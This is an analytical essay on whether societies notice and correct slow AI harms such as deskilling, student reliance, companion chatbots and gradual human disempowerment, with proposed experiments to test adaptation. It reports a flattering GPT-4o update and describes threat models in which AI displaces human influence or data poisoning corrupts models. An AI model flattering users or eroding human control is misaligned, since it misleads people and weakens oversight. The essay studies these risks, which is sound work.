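Schools reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. New York City's education department blocked it on school networks in January 2023, then reversed the decision in May because it thought students should learn to use the technology. Many teachers have since changed how they assess students. Some American universities have gone back to handwritten exams, and campus shops at the University of California, Berkeley, sold 80% more blue exam booklets over two academic years. The University of Sydney now has two types of assessment: supervised, where staff can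 prevent the use of AI, and open, where students may use it.

Teachers had good reason to distrust unsupervised work. In a University of Reading test published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written exam answers under the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the answers, and on average the AI's answers earned higher marks than those of real students.

Most of these changes aim to prevent cheating, which is a different problem from losing the ability to think or write. But a supervised exam can also discourage students from relying on AI and show whether they can work without it. The students in Bastani's experiment who had used ordinary GPT-4 did very well during practice, and only the unaided exam showed how little they had learned. It is not known whether bringing back such exams has made students learn more, because universities changed their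 exams at the same time as AI improved and more students started using it.

Exams can still miss a decline that affects everyone. If a university gives top marks to the best fifth of each class, the share of top marks stays the same even when the whole class gets worse. To detect a general decline, a school system has to set comparable questions year after year and mark them to a fixed standard. England introduced such a national test in 2017, before chatbots became common, so it has an early baseline like the one that proved valuable at Halley Bay.

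### How long the corrections took

The detection lag in the table starts at the release of each product or update, because nobody knows when a slow harm began or, in some cases, whether one occurred.

| Harm | Detection lag | Correction lag | Evidence of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of unaided skill in endoscopy | Over 3½ years to the first published evidence, which remains disputed | Unfinished: a curriculum exists | None yet that it preserves skill |
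| Flattering GPT-4o update | About 3 days | About 2 days | The update was gone, but milder flattery remained |
| Harm from companion chatbots | About 2 years from Character.AI's launch to the first prominent American lawsuit | 13 to 15 months to the first two state laws | None yet on dependence |
| Students relying on AI for their work | Weeks for cheating, about 20 months for the first large experiment on learning | Unfinished: supervised exams are returning | Hints protected learning in one experiment, but the effect of new exams is unknown |

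These lags are far shorter than the decades it took to deal with leaded petrol, which supports the adaptation view. But the comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the table includes only harms already noticed. A harm that takes twenty years to become visible can't appear in it yet. The quickest responses also followed obvious events, such as strange replies or copied homework, and teenagers' deaths prompted lawmakers to act. The slower parts of the same problems, including loneliness, mild flattery and lost learning, have received less attention and still lack an effective response.

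On the other hand, researchers looked for deskilling in endoscopy without waiting for a scandal. They could because they had a standard measure of skill, the adenoma detection rate, and records from before the software arrived. Few other occupations have both. An office worker who drafts every report with AI has no such measure, and her employer probably kept no record of how well she wrote before.

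## Why societies might or might not correct gradual AI harms

Most of the corrections described so far happened because the people who objected had some power over whoever was causing the harm. OpenAI wanted to keep the customers who complained about losing GPT-4o, and bereaved parents could sue chatbot companies. Pessimists about gradual AI harms argue that people will lose this kind of power as AI spreads, which would make past corrections a poor guide to future ones. Optimists expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to respond, and expect a stronger response than pessimists do.

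### Small harms and a final shock

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Writers on AI usually picture a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a slower route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

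Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves, and criminals attack essential networks through badly secured household devices. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries too distracted by their own crises to cooperate end up at war.

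The attack is sudden, but it is fatal because of the slow build-up before it. The scenario illustrates how such harms could combine, but not how likely that is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, because the world recovered.

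Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for closer monitoring. She wants separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She leaves testing the hypothesis with simulations to later research. If the monitoring worked, it would warn people when accumulated harm passed a threshold, making the collapse she describes less likely.

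### What happens when nobody needs people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that needs no final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though not perfectly or justly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
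3. As AI replaces people, these systems have less need to serve them.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder for people to keep influence over the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and perhaps unable to survive.

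The argument depends mostly on the second step. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and because workers spend those wages, companies produce what workers want. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, companies that keep employing people lose business to companies that use AI instead. More income then goes to the owners of AI systems, and companies produce more of what those owners want.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. An AI-funded government could still hold elections, but citizens it ignored would gain little by going on strike, and machines would obey the kind of order to fire on a crowd that soldiers have sometimes refused.

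Culture has also depended on people to pass on beliefs and habits, so a habit that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep an idea in circulation no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may weaken human influence over all of these systems at once, making it harder to use one to correct another. For example, voters could elect a government that restrains companies by taxing automation. But a company that grows rich by replacing its workers can use the money to lobby against the tax and pay for media that turn voters against it.

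An invented example shows how this could create a point of no return. Suppose that correcting a harmful reliance on AI would take five years if people still did all the work. The pace of correction is proportional to the share of work people still do, and that share falls by 5 percentage points a year. If a campaign for correction begins when the share is s, the share reaches zero after 20s years. By then the campaign has achieved as much as

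½ × s × 20s = 10s²

years at full strength would have done. It needs 5, so it succeeds only if s is at least 0.71. A campaign that starts when people do 90% of the work takes about 7 years, but one that starts at 70% never succeeds, even though people were still doing most of the work when it began. If the share fell half as fast, the campaign could start as late as 50%, so slower change would still help.

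The result also depends on assuming that all of people's power comes from their work. If votes and property kept at least 30% of their original power, any campaign would succeed within 17 years, however late it started.

Some evidence suggests that people keep a good deal of power when nobody needs their work. Rich countries pay for pensions and health care for retired people. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one, so resource wealth doesn't necessarily destroy strong existing institutions. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry. No government has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so these examples can't settle the question.

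Researchers also disagree about how much power votes give people now. In a 2014 study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy outcomes on 1,779 American policy questions. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent influence on the outcomes once the analysis accounted for rich people and interest groups. Other researchers have pointed out that average and rich Americans usually want the same policies, which makes their separate influence hard to measure. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary people have less political influence to lose, but votes would also be a weaker substitute for bargaining power at work.

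Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's influence over each system, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. But they think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have many chances to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. But they argue that a new capability affects society only after companies have built it into products, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have adapted. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to shape the result. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and judges that preparation for catastrophic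 risks is "on track", with work still to do.

They distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, in which people use it in their work and lives. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

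These figures are weaker evidence of slow diffusion than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, but the company had changed a default, so users didn't have to learn anything. They also play down ChatGPT's early growth by noting that it only doubled from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year. By October 2025, the user count had roughly quadrupled from 200 million.

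Their argument also doesn't require that people foresee the harms. They acknowledge that AI companions and the delusions some users developed surprised most observers. Their remedy is resilience, the ability to absorb harm, respond to it and recover. They originally recommended it for catastrophic risks, and now say they should have made clearer that it also matters for diffuse ones.

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor shared Kasirzadeh's concern about accumulating harms, but thought her hypothesis still relied heavily on attackers, whereas they worried about harms from the ordinary course of capitalism. They considered such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Both sides think that gradual harms need attention, and they disagree mainly about how bad those harms could get.

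Resilience takes effort. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. He agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that its effects on jobs have been slow, but thinks its unpredictable dangers may justify restricting what companies can release. In their response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point to cybersecurity, where software that finds flaws far faster than people has been freely available for years. Defenders used it to repair their systems, although the transition was painful and teenagers could bring down major websites in the meantime.

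They admit that American policy on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which decades of accumulated procedure have made difficult. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on widely supported measures such as auditing. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies have since signed an accord that includes outside audits, but the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies would police themselves.

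This admission weakens the case for expecting adaptation, because institutions that adopt technology slowly may also be slow to correct its harms. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. An agency like that won't let AI make its decisions next year, but if it eventually does, it may take decades to reverse the change.

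*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI normal. It concedes that they are probably closer to being right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Its greater worry is how AI might change what it means to be human.

### Adaptation when a threat is obvious

*Always Account for Adaptation* (2026) argues that forecasters often imagine a new threat striking a society that does not respond, an error Schubert calls the sleepwalk bias. In early March 2020, its author was convinced that society would not respond to COVID-19 in time. Most countries did act, many of them aggressively, and hospitals mostly coped better than the author had feared, though the response was late, clumsy and expensive. The essay expects much of the cost of AI to come from adapting to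 it.

The essay argues that most people have poor cybersecurity because attacks on them are rare, and that they could improve it a lot at little cost if attacks became common. The same reasoning applies to attempts to corrupt AI models by planting false or biased text online. If this were easy, advertisers and political groups would all do it, and customers would stop trusting the models long before one government could exploit that trust.

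The essay is less convincing about persuasion. It argues that once people know AI can produce a good argument for anything, a good argument from an AI will no longer sway them. In a 2025 experiment with 1,601 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues labelled some policy messages as written by AI. Most participants believed the labels, but the labelled messages were about as persuasive as those without the label. People may still learn to discount such arguments with experience.

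The author accepts that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities develop very suddenly, in secret and in only a few hands. People can't prepare for an ability they don't know exists, and rival systems can't expose one another if there is only one system. These conditions tend to occur together, so the author assigns some probability to the combination and thinks it might be a good target for prevention.

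Gradual harms are missing from this list of exceptions, and most of the essay's examples aren't gradual. People who lose money to a hacker know about it and can protect themselves next time by changing their habits. Someone who loses a skill may not know, and nobody can prevent a loss of political influence by changing their own habits. The essay claims that "when it really, immediately does matter, people will react", but a gradual harm may matter a great deal without ever mattering immediately.

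A reader raises a similar worry in a comment on the essay, suspecting that many people are resigned to a "new normal" and have not adapted. A streamer the reader watches played a quiz written entirely by AI and repeatedly praised the writing, and only one other person in the chat seemed to notice or care. One anecdote can't show how common this is, but it describes normalization, which the essay does not distinguish from adaptation.

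### Will people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In his view, both contain only feedback that makes the risk worse, as when surveillance weakens the democracy that might have limited it. They omit feedback that restrains the risk, as when job losses provoke strikes that slow automation. Society in these scenarios therefore slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to disruptive technologies before.

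Jedlička describes several ways in which opposition might grow. Skilled professionals, who now fear for their jobs, may be better at organising than earlier generations of displaced workers. People who feel that something threatens their freedom often try to win it back. Expectations can also change what happens, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. If enough people believe that superhuman AI is close, they may force a change of course before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

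He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, while the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to overcome all of these systems.

The scenarios include some restraining feedback, so the charge that they contain none is overstated. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she asks when restraining feedback would no longer contain the damage. In her scenario, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. By Jedlička's own account, Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution. These authors considered resistance and assume it will be too weak. A fairer criticism is that they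 haven't shown how weak it would be.

Jedlička hasn't shown that it would be strong enough either. His historical examples include the English machine-breakers of the 1810s and 1830s, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. A failed revolt may even strengthen the existing order. He expects some people to side with AI because they depend on it for a living or have grown attached to it, as many GPT-4o users had. He also warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by the societies that survived it.

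One of his present-day examples supports the opposing view as much as his own. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. The strike shows that workers can restrain AI, but the writers won because studios could not make new shows without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that source of power.

### Is AI changing society slowly?

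The adaptation view assumes that societies have time to respond, but AI capabilities are improving very quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that this length rose from 60 minutes for a model released in February 2025 to 320 minutes for one released that November. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though it later lowered its results for recent models by up to 20%.

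The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, or about sevenfold growth in a year. The newest models are harder to place on this trend because METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

American firms are adopting AI much more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) cites Census Bureau figures in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At half a percentage point a month, the share would take nearly five more years to reach 50%.

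Laws can take even longer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and education include a requirement for human oversight, and the first of these rules were due to apply in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from December 2027, and others from August 2028.

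The last column of the table assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.2 months throughout.

| Change in society | Time | Growth in AI task length meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American firms using AI rise from 18% to 22% | 8 months | About 4 times |
| EU postpones its first high-risk rules | 16 months | About 14 times |
| RAISE Act goes from passage to taking effect | Almost 19 months | About 20 times |

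Task length does not measure harm, so this comparison does not show that lawmakers are hopelessly slow. People do not lose 20 times as much influence when a model can complete tasks 20 times longer. The speed of deskilling and disempowerment depends on how fast people hand over work and decisions, which the Census figures come closer to measuring. Those figures are still rough, because a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails counts the same as one that has replaced half its staff. Reliance on AI could therefore deepen a great deal without changing the total.

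People can also hand work over to AI quickly when they are keen to do so. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and an AI company is not a typical employer. But the figures suggest that a whole field can change within months once its workers trust the tools.

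As with companion chatbots, lawmakers seem to have acted sooner on harms with identifiable victims than on the gradual transfer of decisions to machines. The RAISE Act is mainly about preventing disasters. The European law that postponed the rules on hiring and education also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026.

### The remaining disagreements

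Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect harms to correct themselves, and Kasirzadeh does not think collapse is inevitable. All three want many institutions to watch for harm and be ready to respond, but they disagree about several matters of fact and reach different conclusions.

One question is whether adoption will stay slow as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the technology, in habits, regulations and organisations, so even AI that could improve itself would not overcome them. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will weaken these obstacles, because a company or country that keeps people in charge will fall behind one that doesn't. Each view is plausible for some kinds of work. A hospital has to satisfy its regulators before it can remove a doctor, but an online retailer can replace its copywriters in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their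 whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

Whether societies correct gradual AI harms also depends on how widely power over AI is spread. According to the adaptation essay, competing systems should expose each other's manipulation. This requires that several groups have comparable systems and that the public knows what those systems can do. But competition wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because rival companies may expose each other's lies while all of them replace their workers with AI.

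It is also uncertain how much influence people would keep if their work were no longer needed. The optimists mostly don't address this, because they expect people to remain necessary for a long time. The question may not matter for decades if they are right, but otherwise the influence people keep could determine whether voters can still reverse the change.

The last disagreement is about when unrest would come. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual disempowerment scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and he sees this possibility as a reason to doubt a smooth decline. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose power along the way, the unrest might come too late to change anything.

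## Tests that would tell bias from reasonable expectation

No evidence so far shows both what people expect to happen to a slow AI harm and whether they are right. A survey experiment could show whether people worry less about slow harms because they expect adaptation, but its harms would be imaginary, so it could not show whether that expectation is accurate. To find out, researchers have to follow real harms over time. They can compare complaints with measured damage, score people's forecasts, and take AI away from its users to see whether lost skills return. Researchers have already done parts of this work in surveys, forecasting panels and trials from 2025 and 2026.

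### One harm at two speeds

Suppose researchers describe a town where AI will have put 20% of office workers out of work by 2046 if nothing stops it. They randomly assign each participant to one of four groups. Two groups read that the losses will build by one percentage point a year. The other two read that no office worker will lose a job to AI until 2046, when the full 20% will lose their jobs at once. At each speed, one group learns that the town can retrain workers and attract new employers, and the other learns that no such response can work. Everyone then rates their concern from 1 to 10.

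The measure is how much more concern the sudden version causes than the gradual one. Both views predict a gap when the town can respond. If expected adaptation explains the gap, it should vanish when adaptation is impossible. If people neglect slow harms because no single step alarms them, it should remain. Some invented averages illustrate the two patterns:

| Condition | Gradual | Sudden | Gap |
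| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptation possible, on either view | 5.6 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Adaptation ruled out, if people were expecting it | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Adaptation ruled out, if people were neglecting slow harm | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

The researchers need enough people to tell a gap of 0.9 from a gap of 0. If n people are in each group and ratings have a standard deviation of σ, each group's average has a sampling variance of σ²/n. The difference between the two gaps combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is 2σ/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). To detect a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, the researchers therefore need about

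n = 4 × (2.8 / 0.40)² = 196 people in each group, or 784 in all.

The 0.40 figure comes from the frozen-lake experiment. Liu and colleagues found standard deviations of about 2.2 points there, so 0.40 corresponds to roughly 0.9 points on a 10-point scale. It is only a rough guide, because that experiment compared two pictures of gradual change. If ruling out adaptation removed only half of a 0.40 gap, the researchers would need 784 people in each group. They would also want more than 196 people in each group to support the adaptation view, which predicts no gap, because with 196 an estimated gap of zero would still be consistent with a true gap of up to 0.2 standard deviations.

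The result could be misleading if concern reaches the top of the scale once adaptation is impossible, because the gap would then shrink even if people were still neglecting the slow harm. Asking how much tax people would pay to prevent the job losses avoids this, since that answer has no upper limit.

Fixing the final harm and its date also leaves the two versions unequal. By 2046, the gradual version has done as much damage as losing 10% of office jobs for 20 years, while the sudden version has done none. If adaptation is impossible, someone who counts this earlier damage should worry more about the gradual version, so equal ratings could hide a bias. The researchers could add a version in which all the jobs disappear in 2036. It does the same total damage by 2046 as the gradual one, but people may worry about it more because the full loss comes sooner.

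People may also refuse to believe that nothing can be done. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) suggests that a written scenario can persuade them. In its survey experiment, people who read about a government that had become irreversibly dependent on AI agreed more strongly than a comparison group that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. The difference was 1.57 points on the answer scale (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.87). They also trusted the government less. The scenarios differed in the kind of problem they described, so the experiment offers a way to present adaptation as impossible but doesn't test whether the speed of a harm affects concern.

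People may be no less concerned about gradual harms than about sudden ones, in which case there is no gap to explain. When climate psychologists showed people either a linear or a nonlinear forecast of warming, the shape of the forecast didn't affect how risky they thought climate change was. This could mean that speed doesn't matter, or that a short text can't change anyone's mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a check for the second possibility, in which one group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI to test whether a single reading session could shift views at all.

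The town experiment should also measure how much of the harm people expect to remain in 2046, because existing AI surveys measure worry but not expected adaptation. If people who expect the same remaining harm still worry less about the gradual version, something other than expected adaptation is lowering their worry.

### Complaints compared with damage

To tell normalization from adaptation, researchers need to measure a harm as well as the complaints about it. The number of complaints equals the amount of harm multiplied by the number of complaints per unit of harm. Suppose that complaints about dependence on chatbots halve over five years, while the share of adults who fail an unaided writing test falls only from 20% to 18%. The harm is then 0.9 times its old level, and this improvement accounts for

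ln(0.9) / ln(0.5) ≈ 15%

of the fall in complaints, measured on a logarithmic scale. People have become less ready to complain, which explains the rest.

The boiling-frog view predicts this pattern, or a worse one in which the harm grows as complaints fade. The adaptation view predicts that the harm falls too, and the evidence for it would be stronger if the fall came after complaints had prompted someone to act. Moore and colleagues made this kind of comparison for weather, using mood to measure harm.

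For AI, data on people's reactions are easier to find than data on harm. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two survey waves and finds that people wanted more human control over decisions after the boom. Hiring was a partial exception, because the share of people content to let AI decide under human oversight rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.1%. Further surveys could show whether the demand for control fades as AI becomes familiar.

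*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) follows AI users over three waves. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, which the paper interprets as part of deskilling. But routine use isn't a harm in itself, and some of the paper's other evidence is people's confidence in solving problems or checking the AI's answers, which can change independently of their skill. The survey would be much more useful if participants also solved a few problems unaided in each wave.

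Incident records have the opposite weakness, because they describe harm but miss most gradual harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains how language models sort reports from the public AI Incident Database by type and severity. Such a database can include a teenager's death or a faulty arrest, but it would miss a slight decline in writing ability across a million people because nobody would file a report about it.

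Trends in severity are hard to trust even for the incidents the tracker contains. When two expert reviewers independently rated 10 incidents, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The tracker's staff plan to reclassify the whole database with a newer model. This is wise, because if they used it only for new reports, a difference in how the two models classify incidents could look like a change in the harm.

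Gradual disempowerment is even harder to test, because there is no agreed way to measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for military systems alone, and suggests that long-running studies might then detect it before the worst effects occur. Skills are a better place to start, because England's national school test and adenoma detection rates in endoscopy already provide fixed measures.

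The main confound is a change in who complains and why. News of a lawsuit can increase complaints even when the harm is steady, and people who think complaining is pointless may stop without having adapted to the harm. Following the same people over time helps, as does recording both what they mention unprompted and what they say when asked, since the two can differ.

### Forecasts of harms and responses

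Researchers could also ask people to predict specific slow harms and specific responses to them, and later check who was right. They might ask whether unaided detection rates at a group of hospitals will fall by at least three points by 2030, and whether those hospitals will require regular practice without AI by then. A common score for such forecasts is the squared error, where lower is better. Someone who gave a response a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

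If the boiling-frog view is right, people will underestimate slow harms or overestimate the responses to them, and they will make this error less with sudden harms. If the adaptation view is right, people will correct about 70% of the harms that forecasters gave a 70% chance of correction. If forecasters have Schubert's sleepwalk bias, people will correct more than 70% of those harms.

Telling these results apart takes many harms. If forecasters say 70% and the true rate is 50%, detecting the difference with 80% power takes roughly

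0.25 × (2.8 / 0.20)² = 49 harms,

where 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no outcome. They would have to be independent of one another, which harms from the same few AI models are not.

The best existing source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Since June 2025 the institute has collected forecasts from AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry. It also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group were especially engaged participants in earlier studies, so they may be better informed than average even after reweighting.

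Some LEAP questions concern slow changes and have answers that anyone can check. The life-satisfaction forecast comes from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, and the last two in the table come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Expert forecast | Where the answer will come from |
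| --- | --- | --- |
| US adults who use AI for companionship at least once a day | 15% by 2030, 30% by 2040 | Self-reports |
| World average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 (5.44 in 2025) | About 5.5–5.6 by 2040 | Gallup World Poll |
| Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies (now two) | About the same in 2040 | Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | 50% chance by 2030 | Government decisions |

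Only the last question is about a response, and that response doesn't address any of the slow changes above it. For a proper test, the institute would have to pair each harm with the responses that might correct it.

LEAP's questions about human abilities come closest to the slow harms in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 73% of experts and 49% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, while 58% and 37% thought it would make them better at making difficult decisions. 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. But nobody will be able to tell in 2046 who was right without an agreed measure of problem-solving or relationships.

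The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%. Compared with experts, the public seems less worried about sudden disasters and more worried about the slow loss of abilities. If the experts are right about both, the public underestimates sudden harms and overestimates gradual ones, which is the opposite of what the boiling-frog view predicts. But the questions had different formats, and experts on AI may know less about human skills than about AI.

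LEAP also records forecasters' reasons, some of which mention adaptation. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules first. At least these forecasters reason the way the adaptation view says people do. The difference between the two estimates doesn't show how much having less time to adapt matters, because AI in the rapid scenario is also far more capable.

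How a question is settled can distort the score. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting a release because the models were already out. The decision followed the question's wording, but such a strict rule can result in a real response being counted as no response.

Respondents may also misread questions that are settled by a vote of the panel. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread one such question, giving their own view of AI progress when they were asked what the panel would conclude. The institute corrected its description but maintained that its main findings stood. Settling questions about slow harms with a direct measure, such as a test score, would avoid this confusion.

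Selection is harder to fix because forecasting questions, like lists of past harms, leave out any harm nobody has noticed. The results could therefore make societies look better at correcting harms than they are. LEAP will also end long before most slow harms have their full effect, so its organisers would need to score forecasts against early signs, such as yearly changes in how well people perform without AI.

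### Taking the AI away

The remaining test measures whether AI users lose skills, whether they notice, and whether the skills come back. An employer could randomly assign workers to work with or without AI for a year. Everyone would take an unaided test at the start and every three months, and predict their own score each time. The employer would then withdraw the AI and keep testing for another year.

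If the boiling-frog view is right, scores will fall while people's predictions stay high, and much of the loss will remain once the AI is gone. If the adaptation view is right, either scores will hold up, or people will notice the decline and recover through practice. If scores never fall, people have no harm to underestimate, and their low concern about this skill is justified.

There is still little field evidence of a lasting loss, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests the opposite. Several recent experiments provide parts of a better test, though none follows people for long.

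Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask a simulated AI to reveal one correct position at a time. From the first phase to the last, people without help improved by 1.95 correct positions a minute, and those who could get help easily improved by 1.32, but this difference could be due to chance. Everyone was learning a new task, so the result is at most evidence that help slows learning.

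Assisted work overstated people's unaided ability, which is a more useful finding for monitoring. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle phase to predict unaided performance in the last one, the predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who hadn't. An employer who looks only at the work people do with AI would likewise overestimate what they can do without it.

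In August 2026, participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) practised 10 fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant, then predicted how many of six further problems they would solve alone. Comparing the predictions with the results can show whether people know what they have failed to learn. Repeating the comparison over a year could show whether a shifting baseline keeps them from noticing a loss of skill.

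At least one experiment found no harm from using AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people diagnosed a problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so the AI may have helped them understand that case without affecting their ability to handle a new one.

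The length of the follow-up matters as much as the size of the loss. After three months, a loss of 6 points would shrink to 0.75 points if it halved every month, but only to about 5 points if it halved every year. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' examinations with the software and those after its removal were about four months apart on average. A temporary loss could have largely disappeared by then, so the test needs measurements during use and at several points afterwards.

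It also needs a large sample. To detect a change from 30% to 35% in the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370 examinations in each phase.

Pedersen and colleagues calculated 688, about half as many. They had more than 1,000 in each phase for the experienced doctors, but only 476 in the last phase for the beginners. Individual doctors' results were noisier still. One experienced doctor found polyps in 13 of 91 examinations before using the software and 13 of 47 afterwards, so the rate nearly doubled. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known growths would reduce this noise, because every doctor would see the same cases. It would also spare patients from taking part in a test of whether their doctor has become worse.

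Small effects need large samples in other fields too. The repeated fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues found a loss of 0.20 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a loss of that size takes 392 people in each of two groups (2 × (2.8 / 0.20)²). A year-long study would have to start with more, since some participants will leave. If those who depend most on AI are the most likely to quit when it is withdrawn, the results will overstate recovery.

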